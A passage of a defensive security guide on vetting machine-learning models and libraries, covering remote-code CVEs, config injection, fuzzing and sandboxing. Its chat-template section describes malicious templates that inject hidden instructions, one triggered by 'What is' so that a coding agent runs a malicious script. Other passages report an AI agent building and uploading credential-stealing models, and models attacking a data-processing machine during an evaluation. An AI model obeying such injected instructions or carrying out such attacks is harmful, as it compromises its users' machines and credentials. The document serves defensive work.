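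For "flagged", the team has to decide how far to trust DITTO. Its rule for code review is that a language model may never dismiss another tool's alert. If the team applied that rule here, a person would still have to review all of PickleScan's alarms, and DITTO would save no time. The team can relax the rule where a wrong verdict would do little harm:

- If DITTO flags a file, a person reads the recorded steps. The team rejects the file unless the reviewer can explain every flagged operation as part of rebuilding the model.
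- If only PickleScan flags a file, the team may convert it to safetensors on the disposable machine without a human review. If DITTO's verdict is wrong, the malicious code runs only on that isolated machine.

Most YOLO detectors would fall under the second rule. Any exception should apply to a single file, identified by its hash, and include the reviewer's reason. An exception for `getattr`, or for every file described as a YOLO model, would also cover a malicious file that an attacker presents as a YOLO model.

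The log should record the file's hash, the scanner's version, and the result, even when the scan finds nothing. DefectDojo, a program for tracking security findings, does not import Fickling's `LIKELY_SAFE` verdicts, so a team that uses it needs a separate record of the files that passed. When a scanner gains new rules, the team should rescan its archived original files. For example, a file that PickleScan 1.0.3 reported as clean in February 2026 could fail under version 1.0.4 in March.

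## Checking the code, configuration and templates shipped with a model

A model scanner checks only the files it can read, usually the weights. A repository on a model hub also contains configuration files and sometimes Python files. For a language model, it contains a chat template too, a small script that formats each conversation into the model's input. Any of these can do harm even when all the weights are in safetensors format.

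### One load call, step by step

Suppose the team has too few photographs of traffic cones at night and decides to generate some. It chooses a model whose weights are all safetensors files and loads it with Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio:

```python
pipe = DiffusionPipeline.from_pretrained("author/repo")
```

Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, traced what the library did next in versions before 0.38.0:

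1. It downloaded one small configuration file, `model_index.json`, and read the entry `_class_name`, which gives the Python class that runs the model.
2. If the entry was a plain name, such as `"FluxPipeline"`, the class was part of Diffusers. If it was a list, such as `["pipeline", "FluxPipeline"]`, the class was in the publisher's own file, `pipeline.py`.
3. For a publisher's file, the library checked the consent flag, `trust_remote_code`. Unless the caller had set it to `True`, loading stopped with an error that told the user where to read the file.
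4. It downloaded the rest of the repository.
5. It read the configuration again, this time from the downloaded copy, and worked out which file defined the class.
6. It imported that file and created the model.

Importing a Python file runs all its top-level statements, so malicious ones in `pipeline.py` would run in step 6, whatever format the weights are in. The flag in step 3 was the only protection against this.

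### How the consent check failed

The library asked for consent in step 3 but imported the code in step 6, after reading the configuration a second time. An attacker could therefore run code without consent by making step 5 find a Python file that step 3 had missed. Three CVEs cover five ways to do this.

| CVE | What the attacker used | Why the check missed it |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | A file called `None.py` | If the caller named no custom pipeline, step 5 turned Python's empty value, `None`, into a file name, but step 3 did not |
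| CVE-2026-45804 | A harmless configuration, replaced during the download | Steps 1 and 4 were separate requests and could fetch different versions |
| CVE-2026-44513 | A custom pipeline from a second repository | The check searched the first repository's list of files |
| CVE-2026-44513 | A model on the user's disk with a custom pipeline from the hub | Loading from disk skipped the download function, which contained the check |
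| CVE-2026-44513 | A model on the user's disk with its own Python components | Same as above |

The CVE records date from May 2026, and Zaban and Shani published their full account on July 27. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026), the developers had put the check in the download function instead of at the point where the library loads code. Version 0.38.0 moved the check there.

The `None.py` trick was hard to notice because the file could also return a working model. The user would get normal images and no error, and the configuration would look untouched.

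The replacement had to happen between two requests, which were about 0.3 seconds apart in Zaban and Shani's measurements and about 0.5 seconds apart according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446* (2026). An attacker could not time this for a chosen victim, but could keep trying on a popular repository. With a gap of 0.3 seconds, briefly swapping in the malicious version once a minute would affect 0.3 ÷ 60 = 0.5% of first-time downloads, or 50 a day for a repository with 10,000 first-time downloads a day.

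The team's rule on commit identifiers would have stopped this attack, because both requests would then fetch the same version, but it would not have kept `None.py` from running, since that file can be part of the pinned commit. The team also requires the option to run a publisher's Python files to stay off, which would have stopped none of the five. An automated check would have reported that rule as met while the code ran, so the rule should also require a minimum library version.

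### Similar failures in Transformers

Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for language models, had a comparable flaw, CVE-2026-4372. Pluto Security disclosed it on June 4, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026). The official description, which INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) reproduces, dates from May 24. A field in the model's `config.json`, `_attn_implementation_internal`, could name another repository on the hub. The standard load call then downloaded Python code from that repository and ran it with the user's full privileges, even with `trust_remote_code=False`. A reviewer who read only the Python files in the model's own repository would not have seen this code. Version 5.3.0 fixed the flaw.

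OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes a related problem in the Transformers 5.2.0 code that loads LightGlue, a model for matching points between two images. The repository's configuration could override the caller's refusal.

CVE-2026-80047 is milder. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) reports that versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 could copy a publisher's file, `custom_generate/generate.py`, into the local cache before asking for consent. If the user declined, the library did not run the file but left it on the disk. CERT/CC warns that a later, trusted load might pick up the cached file where programs reuse cache folders, though it does not demonstrate such an attack. Hugging Face had not released a patch when CERT/CC published the note on September 1. Until a fix is available, the team can clear the folder `~/.cache/huggingface/modules` after each review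 or load models in a fresh container.

A user who has read and approved a model's code could also end up running a newer version of it. Zaban and Shani found that some Transformers functions fetch the configuration first and the Python file later, without checking that both come from the same commit. The library prints a warning but runs the new code anyway. Pinning a commit with `revision` helps here too. If the Python files are in a different repository from the weights, the team also has to set `code_revision`.

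### Configuration that names a function

Some libraries run code from a configuration file without importing any Python file from the publisher. In January 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described three that used Hydra, a configuration library maintained by Meta, to build parts of a model from a text description. Hydra's `instantiate` function reads a name from the entry `_target_`, imports the object with that name and calls it with the arguments listed next to it. The libraries' developers meant the name to be one of their own classes, but Hydra accepts any Python function.

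| Library | Publisher | Location of the name | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo | NVIDIA | `model_config.yaml`, inside the model archive | Version 2.3.2 (CVE-2025-23304) |
| Uni2TS | Salesforce | `config.json`, next to a safetensors file | July 31, 2025 (CVE-2026-22584) |
| FlexTok | Apple and EPFL, a Swiss university | `config.json`, or the free text inside the safetensors file | June 2025 |

A few lines of Python reproduce the mistake harmlessly:

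```python
import importlib

def build(config):
    module, name = config["target"].rsplit(".", 1)
    function = getattr(importlib.import_module(module), name)
    return function(*config["args"])

build({"target": "torch.nn.ReLU", "args": []})           # creates a layer
build({"target": "builtins.print", "args": ["hello"]})   # prints "hello"
```

The first configuration creates part of a neural network, as the programmer intended. The second calls `print`, where an attacker would use a function that runs commands. `build` never opens the weights file, so in both cases it can be a flawless safetensors file, and a scanner that examines only the weights would find nothing wrong.

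Even a safetensors file can carry the name of a function to run, as happened with FlexTok. The library safely decoded the file's free-text metadata with `ast.literal_eval`, but then passed the result to Hydra, which can run code. This combination was unsafe even though each part worked as documented.

Hydra's developers responded with a warning and a denylist of dangerous functions, which had not been released as of January 2026. Unit 42 found the denylist easy to evade. Many modules import other modules, so the same function is available under several names, and the denylist checks only the text of the name. Allowing every name that begins with `nemo.` would fail for the same reason, because one of NeMo's modules imports Python's `os` module.

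NVIDIA's fix therefore searches the whole configuration, including nested entries, and checks the beginning of each name against an allowlist. It then imports the object and checks its class and the module that actually defines it. In its own code, the team can avoid importing by name if it lists the permitted classes in a fixed dictionary, such as `{"relu": torch.nn.ReLU}`, as it did for the worker's decoders. A name that isn't in the dictionary, such as `builtins.print`, then causes an error before anything runs. If a permitted class takes arguments, the function should check those too, because an argument can be a file path or the name of another function.

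As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no malicious models that used these flaws. In October 2025, it identified more than a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face, and almost 50 of them used Hydra in some way. Using Hydra is not a vulnerability in itself, but when the team adopts a model library, it should search the source for `instantiate` and find out who controls the configuration passed to it.

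### Chat templates and bytes after the last tensor

An object detector has no chat template, but the team would get one if it added a language model to write captions. The template is a short program written in Jinja, a language for generating text from templates. It is stored in the metadata of a GGUF file, or usually in `tokenizer_config.json` or `chat_template.jinja` for models in other formats.

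A malicious template can contain code written to break out of the program that fills it in and run commands directly. This usually fails because Transformers fills in templates in a sandbox, and programs such as `llama.cpp` use a restricted engine that doesn't run on Python. A server that uses Jinja without a sandbox has neither protection.

The more practical attack uses the template for its normal purpose of adding text to the conversation. The added text is an instruction that the model treats as if it came from the operator, and the user never sees it in the chat window. Because the weights are unchanged, tests of the model with a clean template do not detect the attack.

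GGUF files have a second hiding place. The header and tensor table give the position of every tensor, and programs that load the file read only those positions. An attacker can append a complete program after the last tensor without affecting the model. (The safetensors loader rejects such a file.)

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, found both methods in use. On November 26, 2026, he scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that 226,310 of these contained GGUF files. Five GGUF models were malicious, about one per 45,000 GGUF repositories, and users had downloaded them 2,428 times by the next day. The word "victims" in Düzgün's title is too strong because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and downloading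 a model did not by itself infect anyone.

Two accounts had published the five models. The table separates automatic steps from manual ones. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) gives the number of downloads for each account.

| Account | Models | Downloads | Automatic | Needed someone to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | 2 | 1,946 | The template told the model to begin every answer with a command | A user had to copy the command and run it, which unpacked and started a remote-control program hidden in the model file |
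| timdedid | 3 | 482 | When a message contained a trigger phrase, the template added a false instruction to download and run a script | A coding agent with access to a command shell had to obey |

Loading the model did not run the attacker's program in either case. The second attack is more worrying for a team that uses coding agents, because the trigger was the common phrase "What is" and nobody has a chance to refuse a command that an agent runs without asking.

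Mir2k uploaded its models on November 22 and 24 but didn't change the templates until November 26. Anyone who downloaded a model before then has the hidden program without the instruction that starts it. A reviewer who checked only the template would have approved those early copies.

Searching for known malware is also unreliable here. One file had half a megabyte of filler after the hidden program, enough to defeat a scanner that reads only the end of a file. The other held the program in compressed form, which removes the patterns that antivirus tools look for. Comparing the file's length with the length its tensors account for works better. If the tensor data starts at byte 6,000,000 and the last tensor ends 5,000,000,000 bytes later, the file should be 5,006,000,000 bytes long, apart from a few bytes of padding. A file 11 million bytes longer needs an explanation, whatever the extra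 bytes contain.

Hugging Face later disabled the five models, but Faisal reports that a copy remained on Ollama, another model-sharing site. Disabling a model on one hub does not remove copies from a team's own registry, so the team should run the size check on GGUF files it already has.

### An AI agent that published malicious models

On November 24, 2026, JFrog reported a campaign that combined several of these methods. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a new account published a model called `llama-3.2-1b-tuned` that contained a program for stealing credentials. The `auto_map` entry in `config.json`, which Transformers uses to find a publisher's own classes, pointed to the attacker's Python files. Two pickle files also contained the program, and the chat template included code meant to break out of its sandbox.

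Up-to-date software blocks two of these three routes. PyTorch's weights-only loader refuses the pickle files, and Transformers' sandbox stops the template. The Python files remain dangerous to anyone who sets `trust_remote_code=True`.

Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine it had been uploaded from and published that machine's secrets, including an OpenAI key, a database password and a list of tasks. From these secrets, JFrog concluded with high confidence that ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive security running on GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested the model. Nobody has identified the person directing ARTEX.

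Five hours later, the same account published a second model that had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning on it. A pickle scanner has nothing to examine in such a repository. The team's policy would still have stopped the model, because the team blocks anything in which ModelScan finds no supported file.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog knew of no real victims. The program sent stolen data to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face, so a firewall that lets servers reach the hub would have let the data out. A team can guard against this method by configuring its proxy to allow downloads from the hub and block uploads.

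### Reviewing a repository

The team can review a repository before any library loads it, in this order:

**1. The reviewer pins the commit and downloads it without loading the model.** The function below copies the files without running any of them. The reviewer replaces the placeholder with the full 40-character commit identifier.

```python
from huggingface_hub import snapshot_download
snapshot_download("author/repo", revision="COMMIT_ID", local_dir="review")
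```

**2. Reviewers should list every file and account for each one.** In May 2026, CSO Online's *Malicious Hugging Face model masquerading as OpenAI release hits 244K downloads* reported on a repository that copied OpenAI's model description almost word for word. The malware was in a file called `loader.py`, so a reviewer who opened only the description and the weights would have missed it.

| File | What to look for |
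|---|---|
| Any `.py` file, including those in subfolders | Why the model needs it; odd names such as `None.py` |
| `config.json`, `model_index.json` | `auto_map`, a `_class_name` that is a list, or the name of another repository |
| YAML files, including those inside archives | `_target_` or any other entry that names a function |
| Safetensors header | Free text that looks like code or configuration |
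| GGUF file | Length greater than the tensor table implies |
| Scripts and programs | Any reason for a model to include them |

If a configuration refers to another repository, that repository needs the same review and its own pinned commit.

**3. Load calls should refuse remote code by default.** Every load call should set `trust_remote_code=False` explicitly, so that a Semgrep rule can find exceptions. The team also needs Diffusers 0.38.0 or later and Transformers 5.3.0 or later. Setting `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` on the machine that loads the model stops Hugging Face's libraries from fetching anything from the hub, which would have blocked CVE-2026-4372 even in an old version. Few repositories on Hugging Face contain custom code, so refusing it affects few models.

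**4. The team should vendor any code the model needs.** Vendoring means copying the code into the team's own repository and maintaining it there, so that the team's analyzers and reviewers treat it like any other code. The program should import the class by name from that copy, and the team should delete `auto_map` from its copy of the configuration. Saving the publisher's repository to disk and loading it from there is not enough, because older versions of Diffusers skipped the consent check for local files.

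**5. Comparing the chat template with the original publisher's.** Many models on the hub are conversions or fine-tuned versions of a well-known model. The reviewer extracts the template from the file and compares its text with the template in the original publisher's repository. Some differences are legitimate fixes, but an added instruction, or a condition that depends on what the user writes, is grounds for rejecting the model. Running a few test conversations is a weaker check, because they may not contain the phrase that triggers the condition. The team can also replace the supplied template with the original, which `llama.cpp` allows with the option `--chat-template-file`.

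**6. Comparing changes before every update.** Before moving to a new commit, the team should repeat the review for every file that changed. An ordinary comparison tool cannot show a changed template inside a GGUF file of several gigabytes, so the script should first extract the metadata from both versions. The team should compare against its own saved copy because, as Zaban and Shani point out, a publisher can push malicious code briefly and then remove the commit from the repository's history, leaving nothing on the hub to compare.

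Dataset repositories need the same checks as model repositories. In July 2026, according to Zaban and Shani, a malicious dataset ran code on one of Hugging Face's data-processing machines, and the intruder then collected cloud credentials. OpenAI later said its models had carried out the attack during an evaluation for which it had reduced their safeguards.

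## Fuzzing the native code under machine-learning libraries

A model whose files pass every check can still trigger a bug in the libraries that run it. PyTorch, TensorFlow and most image decoders do most of their computation in C++ or GPU code, where a bug can crash the service that uses them or corrupt its memory. Fuzzing is a way to find such bugs by running the code on many generated inputs.

### How a Python call can corrupt memory

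When the detector applies a layer, a short Python function passes the tensor and the layer's settings to a compiled routine. Each library has one version of the routine for the main processor (CPU) and usually another for the graphics card (GPU). C++ and GPU code generally doesn't check indexes while a program runs, as Python does for lists, so a routine that miscalculates a position from the tensor's shape reads or overwrites whatever memory is at that position.

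*GPU-Fuzz* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a PyTorch bug that a few lines of Python can trigger. The code uses PyTorch to average a 40 × 40 × 40 tensor into an output of 40 × 1 × 67,108,607, about 2.7 billion numbers. The GPU routine's boundary checks were flawed, so it wrote outside the memory reserved for the result, and PyTorch reported no error. GPUs do not stop a program from overwriting its own instructions, so an attacker might use such a write to change what the GPU executes.

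A wrong length in a file can have a similar effect. NVD's *CVE-2026-65918 Detail* describes a flaw in torchvision, PyTorch's image library, whose GIF decoder copied data without limiting the length to what was available. A malicious or merely truncated GIF could crash the program or expose neighboring memory. According to Wiz's *CVE-2026-65918*, the developers merged a fix on June 22, 2026, and the flaw became public on July 23. It affects versions up to and including 0.28.0. The example team could encounter such a file in its web images or its users' uploads.

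### Library operations and file parsers

The GPU fault is in a library operation that takes tensors and settings, while the GIF flaw is in a parser that reads the bytes of a file. Model files also have parsers, and OSV's *PYSEC-2025-196* (2025) records memory corruption in a PyTorch 2.6.0 function that loads models in the flatbuffer format.

Parsers are simpler to fuzz because they take bytes as input, which a fuzzer produces directly. The fuzzer should start from small valid files, since random bytes usually fail the first format check. For example, the first eight bytes of the 96-byte safetensors file described earlier contain the header length, 64. If the fuzzer changes this to 255, the header would end at byte 263, 167 bytes past the end of the file. A correct parser reports an error, but one that never compares the length with the file size reads past the end of the file. For formats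 stored in a ZIP archive, the fuzzer should alter the contents and then rebuild the archive, because otherwise a checksum error may end the test before the inner parser runs.

### The procedure, step by step

1. **Choose an entry point.** The best one is a function that receives data from outside the team.
2. **Write a harness.** This small program receives bytes from the fuzzer, turns them into arguments and calls the function.
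3. **Generate suitable inputs.** Most should satisfy the function's rules on types and shapes, so that they get past its argument checks.
4. **Measure coverage.** The team compiles the code with instrumentation that records which branches run. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps any input that reaches a new branch and mutates it further.
5. **Attach a sanitizer.** AddressSanitizer reports invalid memory accesses in C and C++ code. NVIDIA's compute-sanitizer does this for GPU code.
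6. **Reduce the failing input.** The team removes bytes or shrinks dimensions for as long as the failure persists, then checks whether the ordinary Python call also fails.
7. **Report the bug.** A report needs a short script, the library version and the sanitizer's output. If an outsider could trigger the failure, the team should report it privately.

Qin, Naziri and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs*, show how a harness turns bytes into a tensor. Their tool, FlashFuzz, has a language model write a harness for each function, then runs it with the fuzzer libFuzzer. In one example, the first byte, 19, selects the number type. The harness supports 12 types, so it divides 19 by 12 and uses the remainder, 7, which stands for 32-bit floating-point numbers. The second byte sets the number of dimensions to 2, the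 next eight bytes give the shape 3 × 4, and the following 48 bytes supply the 12 values. Changing the first byte to 20 selects 8-bit integers, so the 12 values take up only 12 bytes.

The harness must also respect relationships between arguments. A convolution, the basic operation of most object detectors, slides a small filter over an image. TensorFlow's version takes an image tensor (batch, height, width, channels), a filter (height, width, input channels, output channels) and four strides, or step sizes. Without padding or gaps in the filter, the formula that Li and colleagues use for the output height simplifies to:

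output height = (image height − filter height) ÷ stride + 1

The division rounds down, and the same formula gives the width.

| Image | Filter | Strides | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 5, 1 | 3, 3, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Valid: 3 × 3 output with 2 channels |
| 1, 5, 5, 1 | 3, 3, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 2, 1 | Valid: 2 × 2 output |
| 1, 3, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Valid: 1 × 1 output, the smallest possible |
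| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Invalid: the output height would be −1 |
| 1, 5, 5, 3 | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Invalid: the image has 3 channels, but the filter expects 2 |
| 1, 5, 5, 1 | 3, 3, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | Invalid: the formula would divide by zero |
| 5, 5, 1 | 3, 3, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Invalid: the image has only three dimensions |

The library should compute an answer for each valid row and return an ordinary error for each invalid one, so a crash on either is a bug.

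If a fuzzer chose both channel counts at random from 1 to 16, they would match once in 16 tries on average. The FlashFuzz harness avoids this by copying the image's channel count into the filter. GPU-Fuzz gives its rules to a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities. Two of its developers spent about a month extracting 45 rules for 13 operations from the documentation. Such rules can be too strict. Li and colleagues mention one that requires the image to be larger than the filter, which would exclude the valid boundary case in the third row.

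### Recognizing a failure

| Sign of failure | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The program crashes | Some invalid memory accesses, failed internal checks, division by zero | Memory errors that do not stop the program, and wrong answers |
| A sanitizer reports an error | Memory errors, even if the program continues | Wrong answers from code that uses memory correctly |
| CPU and GPU give different answers | Faults in one version of the routine | Faults in both versions, and small differences |
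| Two libraries give different answers | Faults in one library | Faults that both libraries share |
| The answer is infinite or not a number | Overflow and undefined arithmetic | Wrong answers that look like ordinary numbers |

Sanitizers matter most for GPU code. GPU-Fuzz found 13 bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle. Seven were invalid memory accesses, and five of those corrupted memory without raising an error in the Python program.

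Comparing CPU and GPU results requires a tolerance, because CPUs and GPUs round differently. FlashFuzz uses a relative tolerance of 0.01 and an absolute tolerance of 0.001. If it adds the two in the usual way, results of 100 and 101 count as equal. The comparison also misses any mistake that both versions share. Duan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Deep Learning Library APIs via Cross-Framework Differential Fuzzing*, compared matching operations from seven libraries and found 72 discrepancies, 68 of them differing outputs. They reran 50 of the cases on both CPU and GPU and found no differences between the two.

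Comparing libraries can also miss bugs that the libraries share, such as one in the function `i0`. For an input of 713, the correct value is about 6.7 × 10<sup>307</sup>, which fits in a 64-bit floating-point number. SciPy returned infinity because it first calculated e<sup>713</sup>, about 4.5 × 10<sup>309</sup>, which is too large, and only then scaled it down. Duan, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs for Document-Guided Fuzzing of Python Libraries*, found the same defect in NumPy, TensorFlow, JAX, PaddlePaddle, MindSpore and PyTorch, so comparing any two of these libraries on that input would probably have shown agreement. The researchers caught the error by checking for infinite results where the documentation implied a finite one.

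### What recent experiments found

Earlier fuzzers introduced most of the ideas behind these tools. FreeFuzz collected example calls from open-source code, DocTer extracted input rules from documentation, and TitanFuzz used a language model to write whole test programs. A newer tool, Centaur, uses a language model to learn input rules and a solver to apply them. *Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* (2026) reports that more than 98% of the inputs Centaur generated were valid.

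| Tool | Libraries | Bugs reported | Confirmed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashFuzz (September 2025) | 2 | 47 | 41 | 8 |
| Centaur (January 2026) | 2 | 26 | 18 | 1 |
| GPU-Fuzz (February 2026) | 3 | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| XAMT, the cross-library comparison (August 2026) | 7 | 72 | 25 | 23 |
| VistaFuzz, guided by documentation (August 2026) | 12 | 74 | 47 | 38 |

These totals can't be used to rank the tools, because the studies differ in running time, library versions and what counts as a separate bug. For example, VistaFuzz's 74 reports describe 48 distinct defects, and 17 of them concern the overflow in `i0` and the closely related `i1`.

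Qin, Naziri and colleagues compared FlashFuzz with ACETest, PathFinder and TitanFuzz, allowing ten minutes per function. FlashFuzz covered up to 213% more branches. On TensorFlow, however, its lead over TitanFuzz was marginal throughout, and its lead over ACETest became marginal after three minutes.

Running more inputs did not always find proportionally more crashes. On the TensorFlow functions that both tools support, FlashFuzz ran 59 million inputs and found 25 distinct crashes, while TitanFuzz ran about 111,000 and found 13. They had only one crash in common, so together they found 37.

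FlashFuzz then ran for eight hours on each function in newer versions of PyTorch and TensorFlow. Of the 42 bugs that developers confirmed or were still considering, 14 were differences between CPU and GPU, 8 were invalid memory accesses that stopped the program, and 7 were arithmetic exceptions. PyTorch's developers rejected four other reports because the behavior matched the documentation or the difference between CPU and GPU was acceptable.

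About 92–95% of FlashFuzz's inputs were valid for TensorFlow and 63–66% for PyTorch, but these figures are not comparable because TensorFlow does some of its checking only in Python, which FlashFuzz bypasses. Inputs that an ordinary user could never submit may therefore count as valid, so the researchers reported only bugs they could reproduce from Python.

#### Wrong results without a crash

*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes TransFuzz, a tool that looks for bugs that produce no crash or error message. TransFuzz starts from a bug that developers have already fixed. A language model extracts the conditions that triggered the bug and the check that would detect it, then adapts both to functions with a similar purpose. For example, on a machine without a GPU, one PyTorch function raised an error instead of reporting that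 the machine lacked a certain number format. TransFuzz tested the equivalent function for another type of hardware and found that it gave a wrong answer.

Using 7,466 past PyTorch issues, TransFuzz found 31 silent bugs and 25 crashes in PyTorch, plus 23 crashes in TensorFlow and MindSpore. Comparing CPU and GPU results could not have detected 30 of the silent bugs, and 23 had existed for more than three years. Not all of the silent bugs affect a model's results. They include seven misleading messages, four wrong outputs and one wrong gradient, which could distort training.

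In the same study, five older tools each found between 0 and 8 crashes in PyTorch 2.6. The comparison favors TransFuzz because the shared list of functions included those where it had already found bugs. On PyTorch 2.2, PathFinder found 24 crashes and TransFuzz found 22.

Running TransFuzz's language models for the PyTorch tests cost $89. About 29% of its silent-bug reports were false positives. One typical mistake, which the tool's validation step caught, was an adapted test that applied a rule for multiplication to the remainder of a division. The test required the result to stay the same when the two inputs were swapped, which is true of multiplication but not of remainders.

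#### Using the documentation

VistaFuzz uses a language model to turn each function's documentation into a structured list of its parameters' types, shapes and relationships, then checks the list against the function's actual parameters. Duan, Mahmud and colleagues ran it for 60 seconds on each of 7,718 functions. About 40% of the functions had relationships between parameters that the tool could use. When the researchers stopped the tool from using these relationships, the share of valid inputs for these functions fell from over 95% to between 32% and 52%.

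On functions that all the tools supported, VistaFuzz covered slightly fewer lines than TitanFuzz in PyTorch (37,332 versus 38,103) and slightly more in TensorFlow (42,965 versus 41,443). It covered more than FreeFuzz, DocTer and ACETest in both libraries.

The study also gives a rare estimate of how many bugs fuzzers miss. The researchers collected 27 known PyTorch and TensorFlow bugs that a single call can trigger and that show up as a crash or a non-finite result. VistaFuzz and TitanFuzz each found 12, and the other tools found between 3 and 8. Even the best tools missed 56% of the bugs after five one-minute runs per function, so a clean fuzzing run of this length is weak evidence that a function is safe.

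For the example team, the results on OpenCV, a common image-processing library, may matter most. Developers confirmed all nine of VistaFuzz's reports, eight of which were crashes. But the study excluded functions that need external files, so it provides little evidence about image decoders.

### When a crash is a vulnerability

Suppose a convolution crashes when one dimension of its input is zero. If only the team's engineers can set that dimension, the crash is an ordinary bug. If a stranger's model sets it, the crash adds little risk, because running the model already amounts to running the stranger's code. But if a user can set it through a request, one request can stop the service for everyone. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Tensorflow package* includes a one-layer TensorFlow model that worked normally on expected inputs but crashed on an input with a zero dimension.

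TensorFlow's security policy likewise treats memory corruption in an operation as a security issue only if an attacker can reach and exploit it through "production-grade, benign models". It lists PNG, BMP, GIF and a few other formats as safe for untrusted input, and recommends a sandbox for everything else. JPEG is not on the list, although most photographs use it. A team that decodes strangers' JPEG files with TensorFlow outside a sandbox is therefore going against the policy's advice, and the developers would not treat a flaw exposed this way as a vulnerability.

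The PyTorch policy supplied with version 2.6.0 excludes more. Nothing covered by its advice on secure use counts as a vulnerability, and that advice covers untrusted inputs as well as untrusted models. Read literally, the policy would exclude a crash caused by a malicious photograph. But in practice, the torchvision GIF flaw was reported privately as a security issue and received a CVE number.

CVE numbers also cover bugs that these policies would exclude, so TransFuzz's 12 CVEs are not evidence of 12 ways to attack a service. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1970* (2026) describes a crash in `ctc_loss`, a training function, that requires local access and has a severity of 3.3 out of 10. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-201* (2025) gives a severity of 5.3 to a bug that made a bit-shift function return wrong results without crashing. Chainguard's *CGA-5vfc-7m4v-3fx9* (2025), a record of CVE-2025-2953, links to both a crash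 that TransFuzz found and PyTorch's warning about untrusted models.

The memory-corruption flaw in PyTorch's weights-only loader is more clearly a security issue. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026) rates it at 8.8. Alexander Lent argued on Red Hat Bugzilla that any vulnerability in weights-only mode is a real security issue because "it's supposed to be a safe function".

Yearly CVE counts are a poor measure of how many bugs remain. stack.watch lists 201 for TensorFlow in 2021 but only 2 in 2025, when FlashFuzz found 22 bugs there. When reporting a flaw, the team should explain which request or file reaches it. TensorFlow's maintainers also ask who could exploit the flaw and what they would gain.

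### What a team should fuzz first

A team that only uses PyTorch should normally install its updates and leave fuzzing the library to others. Running FlashFuzz for eight hours on each of the 1,151 PyTorch functions it supports would take 9,208 hours, or more than a year if the functions are tested one at a time. Qin, Naziri and colleagues also spent 10 to 30 minutes examining each potential bug.

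Fuzzing is worthwhile where the team has written its own file reader or compiled operation, or where outsiders control what reaches native code. The example team could start in this order:

1. The path from an uploaded photograph to the detector's input, including decoding and resizing
2. Readers for other outside files, such as archives, label files and model metadata
3. Any C++ or GPU operation that the team wrote or modified
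4. Library operations whose shapes or settings a request can influence

For the first item, a harness can use Atheris, Google's fuzzer for Python. Here `prepare_image` is the team's own function, and `BadImage` is the error it raises when it rejects a file:

```python
import sys
import atheris

with atheris.instrument_imports():
    from service import prepare_image, BadImage

def test(data):
    try:
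        tensor = prepare_image(data)
    except BadImage:
        return                              # a normal rejection
    assert tensor.shape == (3, 640, 640)    # the size the detector expects
    assert tensor.isfinite().all()

atheris.Setup(sys.argv, test)
atheris.Fuzz()
```

Any other exception, crash or timeout is a finding. The two assertions also catch some silent faults, such as an image with the wrong dimensions. The team should begin with a few small valid images in each accepted format, add truncated copies, and limit memory and time per input.

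As written, the harness measures coverage only in Python, so the fuzzer cannot detect when an input reaches a new branch inside the decoder. To test the decoder properly, the team has to compile it with coverage instrumentation and AddressSanitizer. If that takes too much work, the harness is still useful for testing the team's own Python code.

Blocking a file format takes less work than fuzzing its parser. If users have no reason to upload GIFs, the server can check the first bytes of each file and reject GIFs before any decoder opens them, which would have blocked the torchvision flaw. For the remaining formats, the team should save every input that caused a failure and retest them all whenever the decoder is updated.

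## Running untrusted models in a sandbox and recording what they do

The team already needs a disposable machine to convert checkpoints that no restricted loader accepts, and the same machine can record what a checkpoint does when it runs. A program must make a system call, which is a request to the operating system's kernel, whenever it opens a file, starts another program or connects to a network. A log of these calls shows what a file's instructions did, whereas a scanner has to work out what they would do, through every layer of compression and every unfamiliar function name.

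*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* tested this approach on 29 published ways of getting malicious models past scanners. Its system, ModelShield, detected all 29, while each of the four static scanners missed some. Every sample did something harmful during the run, so the test covered attacks that hide their instructions but not attacks that delay them.

### Recording one load and one inference

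1. Start a fresh virtual machine with no real credentials and no data except the checkpoint and a few test photographs. A fake cloud key in the usual folder gives a credential thief something to take.
2. Close the network, or send all traffic to a recording server. With the network closed, the log still shows attempted connections, but a payload that has to download its main program will get no further.
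3. Install the loader and package versions that production will use. Finish all imports and hardware checks before the recording starts.
4. Record system calls from outside the Python process and audit events from inside it.
5. Load the checkpoint once and run the detector on one photograph.
6. Compare the log with one from a trusted model of the same family, made on an identical machine.
7. Copy out the log and destroy the machine.

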